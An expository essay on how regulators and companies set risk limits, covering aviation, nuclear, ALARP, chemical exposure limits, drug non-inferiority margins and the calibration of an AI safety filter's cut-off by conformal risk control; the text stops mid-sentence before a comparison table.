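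In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, used a questionnaire to ask 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risk, benefit and acceptable risk of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally thought current risks were too high, which conflicts with Starr's assumption that these were the levels society had settled on. The current risks they perceived also bore little relation to the benefits. But they would accept more risk from activities and technologies they considered more beneficial.

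The original study surveyed only 76 members of one organisation, who may not represent the public. Researchers repeated it almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of US residents, and the ranking of the risks had hardly changed. In both studies, two factors, dread and uncertainty, explained much of how people saw the risks. Dread partly reflects whether people chose a risk and can control it, which are reasonable things to care about, though a regulator who cares only about the number of deaths may treat dread as a mistake. Both studies share another weakness, which is that respondents didn't have to pay for the safety they asked for.

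### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators began with the accident record. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the calculation to British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of such accidents to the aircraft's systems. Severe accidents caused by systems should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking all the hazards together against this target proved impractical. The officials assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic *failure conditions*, meaning system failures that would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, and gave each an equal share:

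$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9}.$$

The requirement is that each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability per flight hour "on the order of" one in a billion or less. A calculated value up to three times higher can still qualify. Secondary sources tend to omit the word "each". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the figure for "failure conditions" in the plural, which a reader could take as a limit on all of them together. That limit would be 100 times stricter for an aircraft with 100 such conditions.

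Matching an existing system carries over the old level of risk without establishing whether people find it acceptable. The calculation for aircraft also depends on a guess that each one has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. An aircraft with 300, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk that officials intended. The FAA says that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, so it has kept the Concorde values. That record is decent evidence for the whole approach but weak evidence for the limit itself, because the approach also includes a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. The FAA warns that meeting the limit alone is not enough and that its values are not goals for the accident rate.

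### Costs, and what is reasonably practicable

Cost-benefit analysis assigns a monetary value to reducing risk. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* gives a simple example. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, so that on average one will die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one death. Economists call this the *value of a statistical life*. A regulator using it would keep tightening a limit as long as each step cost less than $9 million per death prevented, and would accept the risk that remained.

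Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined about 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes and found that they differed considerably in how they valued lives. One approach counts the earnings a person loses by dying early, which would put almost no value on the life of someone who has retired. Despite this disagreement, a regulator can't avoid putting a price on preventing a death by refusing to name one. If it turns down a $20 million measure that would prevent one death, it has valued preventing that death at less than $20 million.

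British law weights the comparison of costs and benefits towards safety. Since a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, whoever creates a risk has had to reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle is called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

ALARP alone does not set a numerical limit on risk. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so, and noted that this use of the word "tolerable" was new. It later extended the framework beyond the nuclear industry in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which its inspectors still use to evaluate risks.

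The framework has an upper and a lower bound, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies it to sites with major accident hazards. Above the upper bound, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Between the bounds, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, with more thorough evidence for higher risks. Below the lower bound, the operator can usually rely on established good practice, provided it is up to date and relevant to the site.

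The weak point is "grossly disproportionate", because there is no agreed factor by which the cost must exceed the benefit. With a value of $9 million per life, a factor of 2 would require an operator to spend up to $18 million to prevent a death, and a factor of 10 would require up to $90 million. Two honest assessors could therefore leave the same plant at quite different levels of risk. Defenders can reply that the bounds limit the effect of such disagreements, and that a fixed limit gives operators no reason to make even cheap improvements once they have met it.

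### How far apart the numbers are

The UK nuclear bounds are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but the unit varies by source. Koessler and colleagues, citing the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, give both as the risk of death of a member of the public per *plant-year* (one year of one plant's operation). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives its individual risk criteria as one person's chance of dying in a year.

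For someone who lives near a single plant, the two units are equivalent. For someone near two plants, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year would allow twice the risk. A reader might also take "per plant-year" to mean the chance that the plant kills anyone. If 10,000 neighbours each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the plant in a year, it would kill one of them a year on average. If the chance of *any* death were 1 in 10,000 a year, deaths would occur in only one year out of 10,000 on average.

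At first sight, aviation's one in a billion is 100,000 times stricter than the upper nuclear bound. Most of that gap comes from the units. Take a traveller who spends 100 hours a year in the air, in an aircraft with 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit. If any of these failures would kill everyone aboard, the traveller's risk is

$$100 \times 100 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-5},$$

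or 1 in 100,000 a year. That is ten times below the upper nuclear bound and ten times above the lower one. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year would face about 9 in 100,000, just inside the upper bound. The comparison is rough, since the aviation figure covers only system failures and the FAA doesn't intend it as an accident rate. Still, the two industries are much closer than their headline numbers suggest.

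The rest of the gap could be deliberate, since a traveller chooses to fly and gets the benefit, while someone living near a reactor may not have chosen that risk.

### Whether there is a true level to find

Starr's method makes sense only if an acceptable level of risk already exists to be discovered. If it does, disagreements between the methods come from measurement error, and better data should reduce them.

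Some researchers treat acceptable risk as something people decide, so that a threshold's authority depends on who adopted it and how. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US nuclear regulator, describes acceptable-risk decisions as an essential step in managing technology. *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) reviewed how one might identify a "socially acceptable" threshold and doubted that this could work. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, and suggest public consultation as one way to involve the people affected. They also point out that the choice of method can reflect an ethical view that people rarely make explicit.

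The discovery and decision views lead to different uses of the same data. HSE received over 150 responses to its draft of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, many of them joint replies from interested parties. Because the respondents selected themselves, the responses are nearly useless as a sample of public opinion, and someone who holds the discovery view would want a random sample instead. They are much better as a consultation, since people with a stake could raise objections and HSE could answer them or change the text. Someone who holds the decision view would want to know whether the people who bear the risk had a real say.

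Each view is partly right. The pressure at which a vessel bursts and the number of people a given dose will injure are matters of fact, but how many injuries a given benefit is worth is a choice. Surveys can measure what people would choose, which helps whoever has to decide, but they can't show that the majority may impose the risk on everyone else.

Both views are also open to abuse. A regulator that believes it is discovering the acceptable limit can hide its own choice in a statistical default, such as taking the average, while one that believes it is deciding the limit can call any convenient number legitimate. If the requirement is whatever the regulator decides, a system that meets the regulator's number can't be in breach. Critics who think the system is still too dangerous then have to appeal to something the decision itself must respect, such as the rights of the people at risk.

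### Why more data don't settle a disagreement

Suppose a company supplies a chat assistant to many settings, such as schools, hospitals and offices, and each has its own true requirement, which is the highest rate of harmful answers it can tolerate. These rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 per 10,000 answers and a standard deviation of 3. If the company sets a single limit of 10 and the assistant gives harmful answers at exactly that rate, it breaches the requirement in half the settings.

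Surveying more settings doesn't help, because it only locates the average more precisely, and half the settings are still below it. To protect 95% of them it needs a limit of

$$10 - 1.645 \times 3 \approx 5.1.$$

More data help the company estimate the 5.1 more accurately. If it has surveyed 100 settings and found an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the 95/95 criterion from nuclear engineering gives a limit of about 4.2, because the company has to allow for the possibility that its sample was unusually tolerant. With 10,000 settings and the same average and standard deviation, the limit is about 5.0. As the survey grows, the limit approaches 5.1 and stays well below the average of 10.

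Poor data can also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose the company estimates each setting's requirement from a handful of interviews, with a standard error of 2. The estimates will have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}$, or about 3.6, and the company will calculate a limit of 4.1 for protecting 95% of the settings, which is stricter than it needs. More interviews in each setting would reduce the standard error of 2, but not the standard deviation of 3 in the true requirements. To learn how much its customers really differ, the company therefore has to measure at least some of them more than once.

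### Rules for choosing one number

The company could adopt the strictest requirement it finds, but this limit tends to fall as the survey grows. The lowest of 100 requirements will typically be about 2.5, and the lowest of 1,000 about 0.3. One respondent who misread the question could set the limit for everybody. The rule suits cases where any breach is unacceptable and someone has checked the extreme answers.

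The average is easy to explain, and it is reasonable if a limit that is too loose is no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which is seldom true in safety. A *percentile*, such as the 5.1 that protects 95% of settings, shows what share of settings the limit will leave unprotected, but someone still has to choose the 95%.

Separate limits can work better than any single limit if the company can tell the groups apart. Suppose half the settings are schools, with an average requirement of 7.6, and half are offices, with an average of 12.4, and each group has a standard deviation of 1.8. The overall average is still 10 and the overall standard deviation is still 3. A single limit that protects 95% of all settings would be about 5.3, which would be too high for one school in ten but for practically no offices. Separate limits of 4.6 for schools and 9.4 for offices would protect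 95% of each group, and the offices would get a much less restrictive assistant.

Koessler and colleagues report that US regulators hold oil and gas facilities to stricter risk thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A gas plant can't easily hide that it is next to a school, but a customer of the chat company might well describe itself as an office to get the looser limit.

### The limit with the least expected loss

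If the company has to use one limit, it can choose the one that does the least damage on average. Let $R$ be the requirement of a randomly chosen setting, $f$ its probability density, and $F(d)$ the share of settings whose requirement is below the limit $d$. The assistant runs exactly at $d$. Where $d$ is above $R$, each unit of excess costs $h$. Where $d$ is below $R$, each unit of needless strictness costs $k$ in lost usefulness. The expected loss is

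$$L(d) = h\int_{-\infty}^{d}(d-r)f(r)\,dr + k\int_{d}^{\infty}(r-d)f(r)\,dr.$$

Now raise the limit slightly. In the share $F(d)$ of settings where it is already too loose, the loss grows at rate $h$. In the remaining share, $1-F(d)$, where it is too strict, the loss falls at rate $k$. The best limit is the point at which the two effects cancel:

$$L'(d) = hF(d) - k\,[1-F(d)] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(d) = \frac{k}{h+k}.$$

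The second derivative, $(h+k)f(d)$, is never negative, so this is a minimum. The best limit is the $k/(h+k)$ *quantile* of the requirement, the value that the requirement falls below in that fraction of settings.

If $h = k$, half the settings should fall below the limit, which makes it 10. If $h = 19k$, the share is 1/20, and the best limit is the 5th percentile, or 5.1. If $h = 99k$, it is the 1st percentile, about 3.0. The table compares three limits, counting losses in multiples of $k$:

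| Limit | Settings breached | Expected loss if $h = k$ | Expected loss if $h = 19k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 10 | 50% | 2.4 | 23.9 |
| 5th percentile, 5.1 | 5% | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Typical strictest of 100, 2.5 | 0.6% | 7.5 | 7.6 |

When excess harm is 19 times as bad as needless strictness, the average is by far the worst of the three, and even the strictest answer is only moderately worse than the best limit. When the two are equally bad, the average is the best of the three and the strictest answer is the worst.

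This is the earlier rule for choosing a margin, $P(\text{breach}) = \lambda/h$, in another form. In that rule $h$ was the full harm of a unit of excess, whereas here it is the full harm minus the usefulness gained by allowing that unit. If the full harm is $H$, then $h = H - k$, and $k/(h+k)$ becomes $k/H$.

The formula doesn't distinguish between doubt about the requirement and real differences between settings. If every setting had the same requirement but the company didn't know what it was, a limit at the 5th percentile would have a 95% chance of meeting it everywhere. If requirements really differ, the same limit is certain to be inadequate for 5% of settings, and they will be the same settings each time. The expected loss is identical in both cases, but the calculation leaves out whether it is fair for the same settings to keep bearing that loss.

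The formula also assumes that the tenth unit of excess does no more damage than the first. If large excesses do disproportionate harm, as when a few more harmful answers turn an incident into a disaster, the best limit is lower than the one the formula gives.

### Who sets the two costs

A survey of requirements can't supply $h$ and $k$, which represent how bad it is to exceed someone's requirement compared with giving them a less useful assistant. The people affected may disagree about that as well. But anyone who picks a limit takes a position on the ratio between $h$ and $k$, just as with the margin.

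The chat company loses sales when its assistant is too strict, while its users bear most of the harm when it is too loose, so a company left to choose the values itself has a reason to set $k$ high and $h$ low. This is a good reason to have a regulator set the ratio, or at least a minimum for it, after hearing from the people at risk. The British requirement of gross disproportion similarly makes operators give safety more weight than its cost, but it does not specify how much more.

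## Deriving limits from health data: exposure limits and drug-trial margins

Regulators of chemicals and medicines can rarely answer their questions by direct experiment. They can't give people rising doses of a solvent until some fall ill, or withhold a life-saving heart drug to see how a new one compares with a placebo. They have therefore developed standard procedures for deriving limits from the data they have. For chemicals, this is an *exposure limit*, the dose people can take in daily without appreciable risk. For medicines, it is a *non-inferiority margin*, the amount by which a new drug may be worse than an existing one and still count as effective.

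### From a dose-response curve to a daily limit

Suppose toxicologists give a chemical to four groups of ten rats. The daily doses are 0, 10, 30 and 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), and the toxicologists find liver damage in 0, 2, 3 and 7 rats. They start by fitting a curve to these results. One of the simplest is

$$P(d) = g + (1-g)\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $P(d)$ is the share of rats with damage at dose $d$, $g$ is the share that would have it anyway, and $\beta$ sets how fast the damage rises with the dose. The best fit has $g = 0$ and $\beta = 0.0131$.

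Next they choose a *benchmark response*, the amount of harm for which they will calculate the matching dose, called the *benchmark dose*. They usually express the response as *extra risk*, the share of otherwise healthy animals that the dose harms, or $[P(d)-P(0)]/[1-P(0)]$. For 10% extra risk, the benchmark dose is $-\ln(0.9)/\beta$, or about 8 mg/kg a day.

With so few rats, steeper curves fit almost as well. The steepest one that the data do not rule out, at 95% confidence on one side, has $\beta = 0.0208$ and reaches 10% extra risk at only 5 mg/kg. The toxicologists use this lower bound. They then divide it by an *uncertainty factor* of 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

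$$\frac{5}{10 \times 10} = 0.05 \text{ mg/kg a day}.$$

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the result a *reference dose*. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), which the agency's software still follows, recommends starting from the lower bound because it allows for random error in the study. The guidance uses 10% extra risk as the standard level for comparing chemicals, since most animal studies can't detect much less than that. But EPA says 10% is not a default for setting limits. Toxicologists may choose 5% or lower for severe effects, more than 10% for early warning signs, and 1% for studies of people. For most purposes, EPA has no guidance on how to choose the level and asks only that toxicologists justify their choice.

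In the rat example, a benchmark of 1% would reduce the lower bound to about 0.5 mg/kg and the limit to 0.005, a tenth of its former value. The assumption about low doses can matter even more. For many carcinogens, regulators assume that no dose is harmless and draw a straight line from the starting point down to zero extra risk at zero dose. If 5 mg/kg carries a 10% risk, then 0.05 carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, before any allowance for differences between rats and people. To keep the risk to 1 in 100,000, a regulator would have to set the limit at 0.0005. No study of ordinary size could show which assumption is right, because it could not detect a risk of 1 in 1,000.

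### Why small studies pushed the older limit upward

Before benchmark doses, toxicologists started from the *no-observed-adverse-effect level* (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which they found no adverse effect. In practice, "no adverse effect" usually means no statistically significant difference from the untreated group. In the rat study, 3 of 10 rats had damage at 30 mg/kg, compared with none of the 10 untreated rats. This difference isn't significant, because chance alone would produce such a result about one time in ten. The NOAEL is therefore 30 mg/kg, even though the extra risk at that dose is about 32% according to the fitted curve. Dividing by the same two factors of 10 would give a limit of 0.3 mg/kg, six times the limit based on the benchmark dose.

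If the toxicologists instead use 50 rats per group and find damage in the same proportions, even the lowest dose has a significant effect, so the study has no NOAEL and any safe dose must lie below 10 mg/kg. The lower bound on the benchmark dose rises from 5 to 6.5 because the toxicologists can estimate the curve more precisely. Companies therefore benefit from running larger studies under the newer benchmark-dose method, whereas they benefited from smaller ones under the NOAEL method.

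Even if a dose harms no animals in a small test group, the true rate of harm could still be high. EPA puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at 49% for six animals, 31% for 10, 17% for 20 and 7% for 50.

In the 1990s several teams used old studies to estimate how much harm occurred at the NOAEL. According to EPA's summary, their re-analyses and simulations found an average response of about 5% to 20% above the untreated group, where many people had assumed zero. The largest comparison used studies of birth defects and other harm to developing animals, with about 20 litters per dose. When the researchers analysed the share of affected fetuses in each litter, which EPA considers the more rigorous method, the NOAEL was about equal to the lower bound for a 5% response. It was 0.7 times the lower bound for a 10% response, so the NOAEL was slightly stricter at that benchmark. When they counted only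 how many litters had any affected fetus, the NOAEL was two to three times higher than the lower bound for a 10% response.

These figures show that the NOAEL was a poor estimate of a harmless dose, but not how many final limits were too loose, because regulators divided the NOAEL by uncertainty factors before using it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has not asked for a general review of its older assessments. In EFSA's current *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, More, Bampidis, Benford and colleagues (2022) reaffirm that the benchmark dose is the more advanced method, but see little need to redo older work where people's exposure is clearly below the limit, for example by more than a factor of ten.

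The lower bound also has a weakness, because it assumes the curve has the right shape. EPA describes a 1999 analysis of lethal inhalation data in which the bound for a 1% response was lower than the NOAEL by an average factor of 1.6 with one standard curve and 3.6 with another. EFSA also now recommends Bayesian methods, which start from a probability distribution for the curve and update it with the data. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts and colleagues, 2026) compared Bayesian intervals with bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data many times. In a small, uninformative study, the bootstrap intervals changed markedly with the number of resamples, while the Bayesian ones remained stable. Stable intervals can still be wrong, however, and the starting distribution influences them more when there are few data.

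### What the factors of ten cover

The first factor of 10 covers differences between rats and people, including body size. A common rule scales doses with body weight to the power of ¾, so the equivalent dose per kilogram is inversely proportional to the fourth root of body weight. A 70 kg person weighs 280 times as much as a 250 g rat, and the fourth root of 280 is about 4. That leaves a factor of about 2.4 for all other differences between the species. For a 25 g mouse, body size accounts for a factor of about 7, which leaves about 1.4 for everything else.

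The second factor of 10 covers differences between people, so it accounts for variation in the requirement, whereas the first accounts for uncertainty about a fact. Regulators may add factors when the data have other gaps. For example, EPA has routinely divided by up to another 10 when even the lowest tested dose caused harm.

Dividing the dose by 100 does not necessarily make the risk 100 times smaller. A person 100 times as sensitive as the rats would face the same risk at 0.05 mg/kg as a rat at 5 mg/kg. The factors would only offset that person's greater sensitivity, leaving a risk that could be as high as the benchmark response of 10%.

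*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* gives the distributions used in a method from the World Health Organization's (WHO) chemical safety programme. The best estimate is that a factor of 9.7, very close to the traditional 10, protects all but the most sensitive 1 person in 100. Protecting all but 1 in 1,000 takes a factor of about 20. The uncertainty is large. For 1 person in 100, the 95th percentile is about 42, or 4.3 times the best estimate. Because 10 is so close to the best estimate, it has about an even chance of protecting 99% of people from any particular chemical.

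### Replacing the factors with distributions

WHO's method makes this uncertainty part of the calculation. WHO's *Guidance document on evaluating and expressing uncertainty in hazard characterization* (2017) comes with a spreadsheet for the purpose, and RIVM's *APROBA-Plus manual 2.0* (2025), from the Dutch public health institute, describes an extended version that plots the uncertain limit against people's uncertain exposure. Assessors describe each factor by its median and its *spread ratio*, the 95th percentile divided by the median. They divide the benchmark dose by all the medians and then by a combined spread ratio $k$, where

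$$\ln k = \sqrt{(\ln k_1)^2 + (\ln k_2)^2 + \dots}$$

This is the square-root rule that reactor engineers use for instrument errors, applied to logarithms because the factors multiply. Multiplying several cautious factors is like adding all the instrument errors at full size.

The published example concerns PCE, a dry-cleaning solvent. The starting point of 3.6 parts per million (ppm) in air comes from people exposed at work, so the assessors don't need a factor for extrapolating from animals. Dividing by 9.7 gives a best estimate of 0.37 ppm. The spread ratios, 1.89 for the starting point and 4.3 for human differences, combine to about 4.9, and dividing the best estimate by this lowers the limit to 0.08 ppm. At that level the assessors can be 95% confident of protecting 99% of people. Protecting 99.9% would require a limit of 0.02 ppm.

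A second calculation in the same paper starts from 4.3 ppm, treated as a dose that caused harm, so the assessors must also allow for how far below it a benchmark dose would lie. Both calculations use data from the same 1995 study, but the limit for protecting 99% of people falls to 0.01 ppm in the second, mostly because it does not fit a curve to the data.

The same steps apply to the rat example. Suppose the animal factor has a median of 4, to account for body size, and a spread ratio of 3. The best estimate for protecting 99% of people is then 8/(4 × 9.7), or about 0.2 mg/kg. Dividing this by the combined spread ratio of 6.6 gives a limit of 0.03 mg/kg. The limit for protecting 99.9% of people is 0.01 mg/kg. The traditional limit of 0.05 mg/kg would protect 99% of people with about 89% confidence.

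*APROBA-Plus*, a presentation from BfR, the German risk assessment institute, explains that assessors using this method must specify a level of confidence, a share of the population and a size of effect for the reference dose. The fixed factors left all three unstated. The distributions are less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because they describe chemicals in general and the chemical in question may be unusual. Someone also still has to choose between a 99% and a 99.9% target.

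### How much worse a new drug may be

In a non-inferiority trial, some patients receive the new drug and the others receive an existing one. Researchers use this design when giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. They must show that the new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which the US Food and Drug Administration still lists as final guidance, defines two margins. *M1* is the whole effect that the existing drug can be relied on to have, and *M2* is the largest part of that effect that patients could acceptably lose.

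Suppose earlier trials found that the old drug beat a placebo by 10 points on a symptom scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 14. M1 is the lower end, 6. If the new drug must keep at least half of that, M2 is 3. A new trial then finds the new drug 0.9 points worse than the old one, with an interval from 1.1 points better to 2.9 points worse. Since 2.9 is below 3, the new drug passes. If the old drug still beats a placebo by at least 6 points, the new one should beat a placebo by at least 3.1.

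The FDA bases M1 on the lower bound because a margin larger than the old drug's real effect could let a useless drug pass. Using one bound from the old trials and another from the new trial amounts to adding two separate margins, which the reactor engineers avoid. In the example, the standard errors are about 2 and 1. With separate bounds, the new drug's observed shortfall must be below 4.0 points to establish that it has some effect. Combining the errors with the square-root rule would raise that limit to 5.5 points. The FDA recommends the stricter method for showing that a drug works at all, partly to allow for small changes in the old drug's effect, but accepts the square-root rule for M2.

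Statisticians in the drug industry objected to M2. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, their European federation, EFSPI, argued that the choice of M2 was subjective and that M1 should be enough, since a drug tested against a placebo only has to show an effect above zero. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA did not provide a new definition in the final version. EFSPI was right that M2 can't be derived from the data, but the FDA has a good answer. If the old drug's benefit is too important to withhold from patients in a trial, a new drug shouldn't be allowed to lose most of it.

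Heart-disease trials now usually aim to keep half of the effect, partly for practical reasons. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so in the example, keeping 80% of the effect would reduce the margin from 3 to 1.2 and require about six times as many patients, assuming the drugs are equally good. The FDA acknowledges that this limits how strict M2 can be.

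The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is stricter in a draft released for consultation. Its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes choosing a margin because a feasible trial can meet it as bad practice. If no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, the EMA wants the company to acknowledge that. It also rejects a preserved fraction as a clinical justification, because losing half of a very large benefit could be unacceptable. The FDA may allow a wider M2 for a drug with some other advantage, such as better safety, but the EMA draft does not let a company widen the margin for an advantage it only expects. The EMA's rule seems safer when the advantage is unproven, since patients would otherwise bear a real loss of benefit in return for a hoped-for gain.

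### When the old drug's effect has changed

The calculation depends on the *constancy assumption*, that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in earlier ones. Suppose other treatments have improved so much that the old drug now adds only 2 points. A new drug that is 2.9 points worse could still pass a trial with a margin of 3, although it would be 0.9 points worse than a placebo. The trial has no placebo group, so its results would not show this. *Through the looking glass* points out that when a trial finds one treatment better than another, the result also shows that the trial could detect a difference, but a non-inferiority trial has no such internal check.

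Running a trial carelessly makes the problem worse because it tends to make the two drugs look alike. This usually prevents a positive result in an ordinary trial, but it can produce one in a non-inferiority trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

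The constancy problem arose when the FDA assessed drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Pooled trials showed that streptokinase reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. To preserve half of that lower bound, a newer drug, reteplase, had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's. It did, and the FDA approved it. But the death rate among untreated patients had been falling as general care improved. If it had halved, and streptokinase still prevented the same proportion of deaths, the lower bound of its benefit would have been 1.05 points, equal to the margin. A drug that only just met the margin might then have been no better than no treatment.

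For later drugs of this type, the FDA switched to ratios. The tenecteplase trial compared the drug with alteplase, which reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase could have a risk of at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo, or 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times the risk on alteplase. The trial's upper bound for the ratio of tenecteplase to alteplase was 1.104, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

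Drug effects seem to vary less between trials when expressed as ratios than as differences, at least for outcomes such as strokes and deaths. The FDA lists six trials of the blood thinner warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat. One of them enrolled only people who had recently had a stroke or a warning attack, and 13.3% of its untreated patients had a stroke or similar event each year, compared with 3% to 8% in the others. Warfarin prevented 9.2 events per 100 patients a year in that trial and 1.6 to 5.1 in the others. The event rate on warfarin was 0.31 times the untreated rate, within the range of 0.21 to 0.41 found in four of the other five trials; the remaining trial, which ended early, found 0.65. Using a ratio corrects for a change in how many patients have strokes, but not for a new treatment that makes the old drug redundant.

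### Drift across successive approvals

A margin can also fail gradually, over a series of trials. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior drug can become the comparison for the next generation, whose drugs can be slightly worse again. If the first drug has a benefit of 10 points and each successor is 2 points worse than the one before, the fifth successor has no benefit, even though each could pass a large enough trial with the same 3-point margin.

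Recalculating the margin for each comparison slows the decline. The first drug has a reliable effect of 6 points, and the second must keep at least 3. If the third must keep half of that, its guaranteed effect is only 1.5 points, and the fourth drug's is 0.75. If constancy holds, no drug in the series should be worse than a placebo, but the guaranteed benefit shrinks to an eighth in three steps. Testing every new drug against the original would stop the drift, though doctors may no longer use the original. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses drugs for preventing migraine, proposes basing each margin at least partly on the comparison drug's own placebo trials.

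Some evidence suggests that margins leave room for drift in practice. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, a 2014 study of registered and published trials, concludes that the margins researchers choose do not protect against a loss of effect on average. It also notes that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. These findings are a good reason to distrust the margins, but they don't prove that worse drugs have followed. A rule that compared each new AI model only with its predecessor could allow the same drift.

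### A bound, then a judgement

Both procedures replace the best estimate with a cautious bound and then apply a factor that someone has chosen. More data of the same kind would change only the bound. With an unlimited number of rats, the exposure limit in the example would rise from 0.05 to only 0.08 mg/kg, because the toxicologists would still divide by 100. With an unlimited number of old placebo trials, M2 would rise from 3 points to 5.

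The factors depend to different degrees on facts and on choices. The first factor of 10 for chemicals is a default estimate of the difference in sensitivity between rats and people, and research on the particular chemical could replace it. The second depends both on how much people differ and on a choice about how many of them to protect. The half used to set M2 is almost entirely a choice about how much benefit patients may lose, which no trial can measure.

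## Calibrating the cut-off of an AI safety filter

The chat company's filter blocks every answer whose harm score reaches a cut-off, so a lower cut-off blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. The company therefore wants the highest cut-off that keeps the *miss rate*, the share of harmful answers that get past the filter, at or below a target such as 1%.

The company needs a *calibration set* to choose the cut-off, because a score of 0.99 need not mean a 99% chance of harm. In the tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the filters Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at classifying texts, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of another filter, LLaDA-Guard. The calibration set here consists of 1,000 answers that reviewers have labelled harmful and that were not used to train the filter. The company scores them all and counts how many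 fall below each possible cut-off.

Developers often choose a cut-off informally. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two such choices, made with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. One maximises the share of harmful texts caught plus the share of harmless texts passed, which treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. The other sets the cut-off at the lowest score of any harmful text, so the filter catches all 100. Even then, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 3%.

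### Two ways to allow for chance

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple correction for the limited size of the calibration set. If $k$ of the $n$ harmful cases fall below a cut-off and the target is $\alpha$, the company may use that cut-off when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 1,000 cases and a target of 1%, nine misses give 10/1,001, just under 1%, and ten give 11/1,001, which is above the target. The company therefore sets the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score, leaving nine cases below it.

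The added 1 stands for the next harmful answer, which the rule counts as a miss. Suppose that answer comes from the same source as the other 1,000 and no two scores are equal. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The filter misses it only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/1,001 regardless of how the scores are distributed or how poor the filter is.

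The full method also covers graded harm. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration set at strictness $\lambda$, and no single loss can exceed $B$, the company picks the least strict setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

This works only if a stricter setting never increases the loss, which is true when the loss measures missed harm. The rule can be stricter than necessary, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to use the allowed loss that is left over.

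The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. With 1,000 cases, the actual miss rate typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points from one set to another, and it exceeds 1% for about 46% of sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues' own test shows the same pattern. They calibrated a program that marks polyps in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. (Variants by Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, make the cut-off vary less between calibration sets.)

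A company that calibrates once may want more assurance about the set it actually has. It can require the *upper confidence bound* on the miss rate to be within the target. For hits and misses, the exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is

$$U(k) = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\ k+1,\ n-k) \le \alpha,$$

where $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the beta distribution and $\delta$ is the share of calibration sets for which the company accepts failure. With $\delta = 0.05$, four misses in 1,000 give a bound of 0.91% and five give 1.05%, so the company may allow only four.

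The stricter rule blocks more harmless answers. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless answers follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a cut-off missing 1% of the harmful answers blocks 2% of the harmless ones. The two rules then compare as follows:

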